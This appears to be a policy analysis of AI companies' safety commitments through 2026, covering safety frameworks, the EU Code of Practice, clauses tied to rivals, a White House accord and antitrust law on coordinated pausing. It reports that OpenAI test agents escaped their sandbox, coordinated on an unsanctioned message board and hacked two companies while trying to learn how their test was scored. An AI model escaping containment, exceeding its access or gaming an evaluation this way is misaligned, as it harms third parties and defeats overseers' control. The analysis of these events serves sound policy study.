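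xAI was the slowest of the twelve. It released a draft in February 2025 and then missed its own deadline for a final version, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, reported in May. The final version is dated 20 August, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), less than three weeks after new EU duties took effect.

Mistral has the least excuse of the six companies that published nothing, because it is still building large models and is close to European regulators. When the Future of Life Institute gave it an F in 2026, Mistral told Axios that its models are open, so the businesses that use them can add the safety controls they need. That is a reasonable objection to some of the institute's criteria, but it doesn't explain why Mistral published no framework, since Meta was also releasing open models in early 2025 and published one.

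Publishing a framework fulfils only part of the Seoul promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the twelve frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did all three. By that measure, only six of the twenty signatories had put the core of the promise in writing, although the Seoul text also allowed thresholds that were not based on capabilities.

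In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied a harder test, scoring companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company had promised to meet these criteria, so a low score doesn't mean a company broke a promise. A more useful benchmark is 54%, three times the median, which a company would score if it adopted the best practice among its peers on each criterion.

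### The European code of 2025

The pressure behind the EU's Code of Practice came from the AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A company can show that it complies by signing the Code or in another way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

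The Code's safety and security chapter requires developers of the most powerful models to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and every update to it. They must define levels of risk in measurable terms and base decisions about development and release on whether the risks are acceptable. For example, a company that promised to test its model's ability to help with cyberattacks would have to say what result it would consider too dangerous.

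About 26 companies signed the Code at the start, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025). Anthropic also signed. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). The Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

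Meta's refusal made less difference than it might seem, because the Act applies to Meta whether it signs the Code or not.

The AI Office can check far more than Wang and colleagues could. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to a model or have it recalled. The public sees less than the AI Office does. For example, Mistral may have given the office the kind of document that it has never published, and outsiders could not score it.

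### Promises that depend on what rivals do

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

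The clause reduces the disadvantage of being careful alone, which in the two-company game is one of the main reasons to skimp on safety. Other companies would also learn from the public admission that OpenAI had changed course. But suppose that OpenAI's model blocks 90% of dangerous cyberattack requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and argue that it had added little risk, since attackers would use the rival's model anyway. If another company then released a model that blocks 30%, OpenAI could make the same argument for dropping to 40%. Through steps that each look small, the least careful company ends up setting the standard for everyone. Even a developer that never signed a commitment could trigger the clause.

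Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among the critics of the clause, according to Fortune (2025). Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the first version, the company would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One of its recommendations for the industry is that developers of sufficiently capable models make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. According to GovAI, Anthropic had previously presented some of these recommendations as its own commitments. Now it says only that it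 will "strive to advance" them. Anthropic also added an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the less careful ones will set the pace and the world may be no safer. It also said the revised policy would make its decisions more open, and the policy provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. The Future of Life Institute's expert reviewers were not persuaded and called the industry's retreat from pause pledges a "moving goalpost". The institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change.

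Anthropic is right that pausing alone could achieve little, or even do harm if it handed the lead to a reckless company. Rivals also have little reason to rely on a promise that the company making it no longer believes in. But Anthropic's new position could let both it and OpenAI keep their word without stopping, if each will stop only when others do and neither can tell when others have. The Seoul commitment on stopping made no exception for what rivals do. A company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, but it made the Seoul promise to governments, together with other companies, and waiting for rivals is hard to reconcile with that promise.

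### Vague, broken and withdrawn promises

A promise can fail in several ways, and critics often treat them all as broken promises.

| Failure | What it would mean for the cyberattack test | Actual case |
|---|---|---|
| Vague promise | The company promises "appropriate" testing, so two days might be enough | The White House commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams" |
| Broken promise | The company promises six weeks and takes two days | Mistral and Z.ai signed at Seoul and have published no framework |
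| Withdrawn promise | The company removes the six weeks from its policy before the next model is ready | Anthropic no longer promises to pause whatever its rivals do |

Broken promises are the easiest to prove, but there are fewer clear cases than the public might expect. This is partly because the White House commitments were so vague, and partly because companies can withdraw a promise before they have to keep it. California can now fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a legal reason to remove a promise it might not keep.

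The withdrawal of a commitment can be hard to notice. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of companies' frameworks and compared each change with the company's account of the revision. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies did not clearly identify 64% of significant changes, and they left out weakenings (70%) more often than improvements (52%). In nine cases, a company changed a file's text but kept the same web address or version number.

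The 64% figure comes from a strict standard that counts a change as undisclosed if the company mentioned the subject but not what had changed. Under a looser standard, the figure is 30%. An AI system from the Claude family did the first round of coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Under either standard, a reader who relied on the companies' announcements would have missed many changes.

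Anthropic has been more open than most about changes to its safety policy. It has published a marked-up copy of every change to its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2, so anyone could see what it removed in 2026. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Openness makes a withdrawn commitment easier to criticise, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop the withdrawal. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) pointed out that no outside body could object or demand a justification when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025.

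### Which promises did companies keep?

Companies most often kept promises that also helped them sell their products. All sixteen White House signatories described what their models could do, which is similar to advertising. Only five published safety evaluations, which might put customers off. All sixteen also joined a forum, which was easy. Far fewer could show that they rewarded outsiders for finding flaws or gave their safety teams real authority.

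Promises to produce something visible by a set date were also kept fairly well. Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories produced a framework, and anyone could see which had not. The promise to stop, which could make a company lose its lead, has been kept least well. In one partial exception, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026 when its framework required it to. That rule was specific and already in force when the dangerous model arrived, and following it delayed OpenAI by weeks without ending the project.

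Continued attention from outsiders seems to have made a modest difference. Tegmark told Axios that his institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that companies had shown little interest at first. Five of the nine companies completed the latest survey. But Tegmark runs the institute, and completing a survey is a much smaller step than delaying a model. METR, the Future of Life Institute and a watchdog called the Midas Project all tracked the Seoul promises after the deadline. The clearest improvement in that time was xAI's final framework, but xAI was also under pressure from EU law.

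Attention from governments probably mattered more, though the evidence is mixed. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. The White House commitments stayed in place, but companies had less reason to fear that federal rules would follow. OpenAI added its clause about rivals three months later, which fits the prediction that voluntary rules loosen when the threat of a law fades. But DeepSeek had released a powerful and cheap model that January, so competition could explain the clause equally well. And Anthropic loosened its policy when legal pressure was growing, just after California's law took effect.

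The four companies that weakened their pause pledges were among the most closely watched in the industry, and campaigners, journalists and researchers all noticed the change. They could embarrass the companies, but they couldn't give Anthropic the assurance it said it lacked, that its rivals would pause too.

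## What produced the joint safety commitments of 2026?

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Less than four months later, it signed an accord at the White House with five other companies, but none of the accord's four points mentions a pause.

### From Anthropic's call to the staff statement

In June, Anthropic was concerned that AI was starting to automate AI research. According to Axios, the company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, expected governments to react slowly. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that month, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who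 needs a full day to greet another tree.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and trying to raise their score, and nobody had told them to attack either company. METR, which investigated the incident, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

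The break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Even so, Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

A week later, on 28 July, more than a thousand employees of rival companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement doesn't mention the break-in. It warns that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to coordinate a slowdown. The signatories therefore asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but left open when anyone should use those tools.

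The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day, when it had 1,134 entries.

| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

About a quarter of these people (267) withheld their names. Many of the rest were senior, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Several people in charge of safety work also signed, including Saachi Jain at OpenAI, Anca Dragan at Google, Summer Yue at Meta, and Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger at Anthropic.

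### A resignation and an essay

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

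Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one.

Coxon was a weak witness to Anthropic's conduct. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, not on a safety team. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at the company only four months and had not seen it compromise safety. He feared that companies under pressure to race would cut corners later. But he was hard to accuse of self-interest, because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. Hubinger's reply came from a specialist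 in the problem who still worked for the company, so Anthropic couldn't easily dismiss the warning as a newcomer's.

Both men had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Coxon's posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

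On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing AI progress. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other companies, including his own, had had similar but milder incidents, so he wanted every frontier AI company to act as if the break-in had happened to it.

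He also explained why he had thought the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time could not deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show these behaviours, so researchers could make good use of an extra year or two.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that he considered a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making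 biological weapons, the easiest of these agreements. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

Dario Amodei's rivals responded quickly. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. Altman agreed that the industry needed "to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Axios later reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body.

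### One accord with two names

Trump and the six companies' representatives signed their agreement on 29 September. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

Mascellino called the agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball called it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They were almost certainly describing the same text, since both reports cover the same meeting, six companies and four points, including a clause on models that hack into other systems. In December, journalists reported the same deadlines under both names.

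Large publicly traded American companies have long used similar layers of controls, auditors and board committees to oversee their accounts, so executives were agreeing to extend a familiar system to safety. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord took up only part of what staff and Amodei had asked for.

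| Text | Speed of development | Outside checks | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff statement, July | Tools to pace automated AI development | No request | The US government, with other countries |
| Amodei's essay, September | Limits on unchecked progress | Embedded evaluators | Companies, then democracies, then other states |
| White House accord, September | Nothing in the four points | An external auditor | The six companies |
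| Amodei's essay, November | A speed limit on self-improving AI | Testing, audits and embedded evaluators | Congress |

### From November to early December

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned from agreements between companies to legislation. He wanted a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

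On 3 December, the White House task force and the companies agreed on dates for all four points of their "nonbinding accord", as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) described it. The companies are to set up their internal teams by the end of December and their board committees by the end of January. They are also to hire auditors and set standards for their controls. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, no one has said what happens to a company that misses a date.

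That week, several companies also signed the Dumfries House Principles in Britain. King Charles III had invited AI developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that works on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text. LaCasse names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among the signatories. The signatories promise AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control. The ten principles also cover fairness, human dignity and the environment. It is unclear whether the principles are binding. An auditor would struggle to check "honest by design", so they are closer to a statement of values than to a safety standard.

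On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Their models had helped find cryptographic weaknesses. The companies had reported these to the government and said they posed no immediate threat to the public. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. *The New York Times* had reported that the National Security Agency wanted both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency, but the companies announced no pause. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

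### Have the companies changed what they do?

The best evidence of a change comes from Anthropic, where embedded evaluators had started work by November. Amodei described this and other voluntary steps as a first attempt to follow his proposed law, and said the company hoped to formalise them over time. The joint statement on cryptography is also evidence, because two rivals told the public they were holding back results. They lose some scientific credit by not publishing an attack on encryption, but probably few sales.

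OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, before both essays and the accord, so the joint commitments can't have caused the slowdown. The accord has produced dates but no audits yet. The staff statement and Amodei's September essay were about a common limit on how fast companies develop AI, but no two companies have announced one.

### Did the break-in or the resignation matter more?

The break-in influenced the accord, in which six companies promised to keep their models from hacking into other systems. They probably would not have made that promise if none of their models had done it. Amodei named the break-in as one of his two reasons, and Altman's reaction was similar. Both had reason to cite danger rather than less flattering motives, but the text of the accord supports their explanation.

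Seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic had already asked for a way to pause, so the break-in does not explain why anyone wanted slower development. The staff statement was also about automated research. Its organisers had most likely begun before 21 July, because more than a thousand people at competing companies probably could not have agreed on a text and signed it within a week.

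The timing suggests that Coxon's resignation led to the joint commitments. In the seven weeks between OpenAI's disclosure and his resignation, the companies mostly acted separately. OpenAI slowed Astra, and both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their tests to add monitoring. In the three weeks after he resigned, Amodei's rivals endorsed his essay, OpenAI announced the plan for a standards body, and six companies signed the accord. Berkowitz described a "sudden surge of public and congressional outrage" that week.

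But some of this work must have been under way already. Three competitors can't design a standards body in a week, and Amodei may have been writing his essay for some time. He did not cite Coxon's resignation as a reason for writing it, and Berkowitz thought the essay wasn't necessarily a direct response. The resignation probably had more effect on when executives spoke and how many people listened than on what they proposed.

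Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike both criticised OpenAI publicly when they resigned in 2024, yet no joint commitment followed within weeks. Kokotajlo, like Coxon, expected to give up valuable shares, and Leike was far more senior than Coxon. By September 2026, agents had broken into real companies, and the industry's own leaders were saying that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Public alarm needed a trigger, but the summer's events had made people ready to believe Coxon.

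### How far did the pressure come from below?

Several facts suggest that *Pacing the Frontier* was not the employee revolt it resembles. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did several chief scientists. Its request is addressed to the US government rather than to the signatories' employers. Almost half the names came from Anthropic, while Google's 191 signatories were roughly a tenth of a percent of its workforce.

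Management helped to write the appeal, so it is weak evidence of whether staff can force management to act. It was closer to a joint petition from companies and employees for someone else to solve their collective action problem. In the letter "We Will Not Be Divided", by contrast, staff asked their own employers to refuse a lucrative kind of contract, but OpenAI and Google signed such contracts anyway.

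The 267 anonymous signatures are the best evidence on the other side, because an employee who only wanted to agree with the boss would have had no need to hide. Some anonymous signatories may have wanted privacy or worried about what a future employer would think, but others probably thought the subject was still risky to discuss. Some signatories also wanted more than the text requested. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved. He valued the statement because it helped create "common knowledge", meaning that people know something and know that others know it too.

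The July statement showed people at rival companies that others shared their concern, which is what an assurance game requires. Before July, a safety researcher at Google might have guessed that OpenAI's chief scientist was worried about the pace of research. Afterwards she could see his name among the signatories, and he could see her manager's. The statement committed neither company to anything, but it made it harder for either to claim that nobody at its rivals was willing to slow down. Company leaders also adopted its wording. Amodei's essay takes its title from the statement and links to it, and Altman used the same phrase in his reply.

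Staff may have a quieter influence through recruitment. Amodei says that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but warned that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may overstate how much a practice mattered to them, which would give rivals a false impression of what attracts staff. Amodei also has an interest in believing that his company's example works. His account fits the spread of safety frameworks and embedded evaluators better than it fits the accord, which the companies negotiated with a president.

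### Was the government threatening the companies?

The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett argued that companies that fear a law may offer voluntary restraint to prevent it. But in September 2026, a federal law looked unlikely. Two days after Amodei's essay, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that agreement in Congress was "elusive". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, at the signing, praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

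Supporters of light regulation were fairly happy with the result. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, though he thought it left questions open. He would probably have been less pleased if the administration had used the threat of a regulator to force the companies into the accord.

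Two of the companies were also asking for a law. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, wanted national testing rules and a power to block unsafe models, and OpenAI's Altman said he would welcome a federal framework. A company that signs a voluntary accord to avoid regulation doesn't usually ask for a law unless it expects that law to be weaker than the one it fears.

But the administration could hurt an AI company without a new law. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, as Lawfare recounted, so executives had good reason to accept a White House invitation. Fear of offending the president can explain why all six companies came and signed, including Nvidia, which sells chips to the others and would lose business if they slowed down. But three of the companies' leaders had already called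 for slower development, which the president didn't want, and fear of offending him doesn't explain that.

The White House also stood to gain from the accord. Duball called it a stopgap for the federal legislation that Trump opposes, and Zuckerberg told reporters that it was only "a start". Most voters wanted more regulation, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. The accord let Trump show that he had acted, while the companies avoided new legal duties. This would explain the difference between what Amodei proposed on 12 September and what he signed on 29 September.

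The threat of legislation grew after the accord, when the Democrats won control of the next Congress in November. A month later, the White House and the companies added deadlines. This timing is consistent with voluntary rules tightening when a law becomes more likely. But companies often settle details after signing an agreement, and the task force might have set dates regardless of who won the election.

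### Share sales and the race between companies

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to look responsible. This motive better explains the accord's terms than the range of companies that signed it. Investors expect a listed company to have outside auditors and independent board committees, but Google, Meta and Nvidia had been listed for years and signed the same text. OpenAI also said that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News. If OpenAI's main purpose had been to prepare for a share sale, postponing the sale would have made the accord less urgent. The delay may also have had other causes, such as the lawsuits and investigations the company was facing.

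A frightening warning can also put investors off. Few companies would choose to say, weeks before a share offering, that products like theirs might take over the internet. Sceptics reply that such talk makes the technology sound all-powerful and therefore valuable. Coxon anticipated this objection and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

Commercial advantage is harder to rule out. Anthropic was leading the race, and Karpf noted that it had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. If everyone slows down together, the leader may stay in the lead. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued more harshly that Amodei wanted to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

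Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei the same day, although Anthropic's competitors should have objected if a slowdown would only lock in its lead. Musk had a customer to please, and a company that is behind might hope to catch up during a slowdown. The theory can therefore explain support from either the leader or its pursuers, since a slowdown could help either, depending on how it worked. But one of its predictions failed, because a company trying to lock in its lead would want the final text to limit everyone's speed, and the accord does not.

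### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The charge seems reasonable because risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost Anthropic, and a government that can block training runs could keep newcomers out. Anthropic also employs people who know how governments work, including Ben Buchanan, a consultant who advised the Biden White House on AI.

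Amodei's plan lacks two protections that a company seeking regulatory capture would normally want. He opposes using a federal law to stop states from passing stricter ones, and he says that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz agreed on both points but thought lawsuits alone aren't enough, because companies' incentives differ from the public's. These positions leave Anthropic exposed to laws from 50 state legislatures and to jury verdicts. They could change during negotiations in Congress, so what the company lobbies for over the next year will be better evidence of whether it seeks capture than Amodei's essay is.

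Other critics think the companies have offered too little. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race. Mowshowitz called Anthropic's own best practice "woefully inadequate" and observed that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. Karpf's main question was whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Amodei partly concedes that point in his November essay, which asks Congress to write the rules.

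Sacks's objection is stronger against private agreements than against a law. Congress can hear from small companies and open-source developers before it votes, but an agreement between the leading companies to slow down would leave those groups out. It could also look like a cartel, since rivals would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful coordination is "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't have to wait for an antitrust exemption to start work on safety.

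## Does competition law stop AI companies from agreeing on safety?

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (which the plaintiffs call SpaceXAI), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction. They rely almost entirely on what executives said in public. They have no leaked emails and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They cite Amodei's remark that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's reply that OpenAI wouldn't wait for a waiver as proof of intent. The plaintiffs allege harm to paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*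 (Scripps News, 2026).

The suit may well fail, because companies that say similar things in public haven't necessarily agreed to anything, and no two have announced a common limit on speed. But it shows why their lawyers are nervous. Competition law gives companies considerable freedom to adopt common safety standards, but much less freedom to slow down together.

### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", so a plaintiff first has to prove an agreement. If a company decides on its own to hold back its model for six weeks to run a cyberattack test, section 1 doesn't apply.

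If there was an agreement, the court next decides what kind it was. A few kinds, mainly fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output, are illegal "per se", which means that judges condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. Judges assess most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, for instance by raising prices or making products worse. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

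Safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to bar its members from competing on price for jobs, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for buyers, so an industry can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is too dangerous.

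In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks judges might be more lenient with AI companies because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who aren't their customers. The same fact could also count against the companies, because protecting a hospital from an AI-assisted attack makes the hospital safer but doesn't make the chatbot market more competitive. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) said the engineers' case arguably prevents judges from weighing such benefits against lost competition.

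Companies have a better argument when a safety rule helps buyers choose. Buyers can't tell for themselves how safe a model is, so a common test could let companies compete on safety.

### Protection for joint research and standards

Two American statutes reduce the risk but don't remove it. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, judges must assess joint research by its effects, and companies that notify the government before any lawsuit can limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. A shared project to build a better cyberattack test could qualify. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). The Act also suits formal projects better than urgent phone calls between researchers.

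In 2004 Congress extended similar protection to organisations that develop standards, if their procedures are open and balanced and include a right of appeal. The protection covers the organisation but not the companies taking part. If the standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic qualified, it might owe only actual damages in a lawsuit over one of its rules, while the three companies could still owe triple damages.

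### The European position

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine violators up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. European law has no exact equivalent of the American per se rule, so companies can defend even an agreement to limit output by proving four things: it improves products or promotes technical progress, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable, and enough competition remains. That is hard to prove for a joint slowdown, but the Commission must at least consider the evidence.

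The European Commission's 2023 horizontal guidelines, which cover agreements between competitors, are fairly permissive about standards. A standard normally raises no concern if any competitor can help write it, the procedure is transparent, everyone can use the result on fair terms and nobody has to comply. A shared cyberattack test could meet all four conditions, but a mutual promise to withhold any model that fails it would not meet the last one, because the companies would have to comply.

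The guidelines also have a chapter on sustainability agreements, such as a promise by manufacturers to stop using a polluting material. Companies can count benefits to the wider public if their customers are a substantial part of the people who benefit. A company could argue by analogy that many patients of a protected hospital also use chatbots, though the chapter wasn't written with AI catastrophes in mind. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes a separate 2023 EU regulation on the benefits of joint research between companies with complementary skills. That regulation doesn't protect most agreements to limit output either.

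### Four agreements, from the safest to the riskiest

| Agreement | What a regulator would ask | What lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about a vulnerability | Did the companies also learn about each other's prices, customers or release dates? | Sharing only the flaw, only among safety staff, and keeping a record |
| Adopting a common test | Who wrote the test, and can smaller rivals afford to run it? | Open drafting, published reasons, an appeal, and freedom to use a stricter test |
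| Refusing to release models that fail | Did each company decide for itself, and would a narrower limit have been enough? | An independent tester, a threshold set in advance, and a quick retest |
| Jointly slowing development | How does this differ from a cartel that limits output? | A law that requires it or, failing that, notice to the government, a narrow trigger and an end date |

Suppose company A discovers a prompt that makes its model attack a hospital's network, and warns company B. The warning itself is low-risk because neither company has promised to sell less or charge more. But if A's researcher adds that the repaired model will come out in March, B could use that to time its own release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told American regulators in its *Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026) that sharing future plans for prices, output and innovation should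 stay "highly suspect". The firm backs many start-ups, which would probably be hurt by an understanding between the leading companies.

A common test needs more care, because companies can write a standard to keep a rival out. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit, arguing that plastic conduit was a fire hazard, packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with 230 new members to block its approval. The proposal to approve it failed by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded a plastic manufacturer $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law triples, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give the steel companies immunity from the lawsuit. AI companies could do something similar by agreeing on a test that costs $10 million when a $1 million test would find the same dangers. Google could easily pay the difference, but a start-up might have to leave the market.

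The third and fourth agreements resemble coordinated pausing, a scheme Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. The developers would investigate the danger, add safeguards and resume once the models met agreed safety thresholds.

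Alaga and Schuett described several versions of coordinated pausing, which carry very different legal risks. In the voluntary version, each company decides for itself whether to pause, under pressure from the public. Felstead sees little legal danger in this because there is no agreement, but a company that pauses alone has no assurance that its rivals will follow. In another version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct agreement but still risky, since one company has to stop work because another company's model failed.

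The companies could remove that link from the third agreement in the table. If the auditor holds back only the model that failed, B can still release its own model, and customers lose one product instead of several. The companies could also give trusted users access to the failed model, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Either change would make it easier to argue that the agreement restricts no more than safety requires. But the agreement would still be a promise between rivals not to sell something, so their lawyers couldn't guarantee that a judge would consider that argument.

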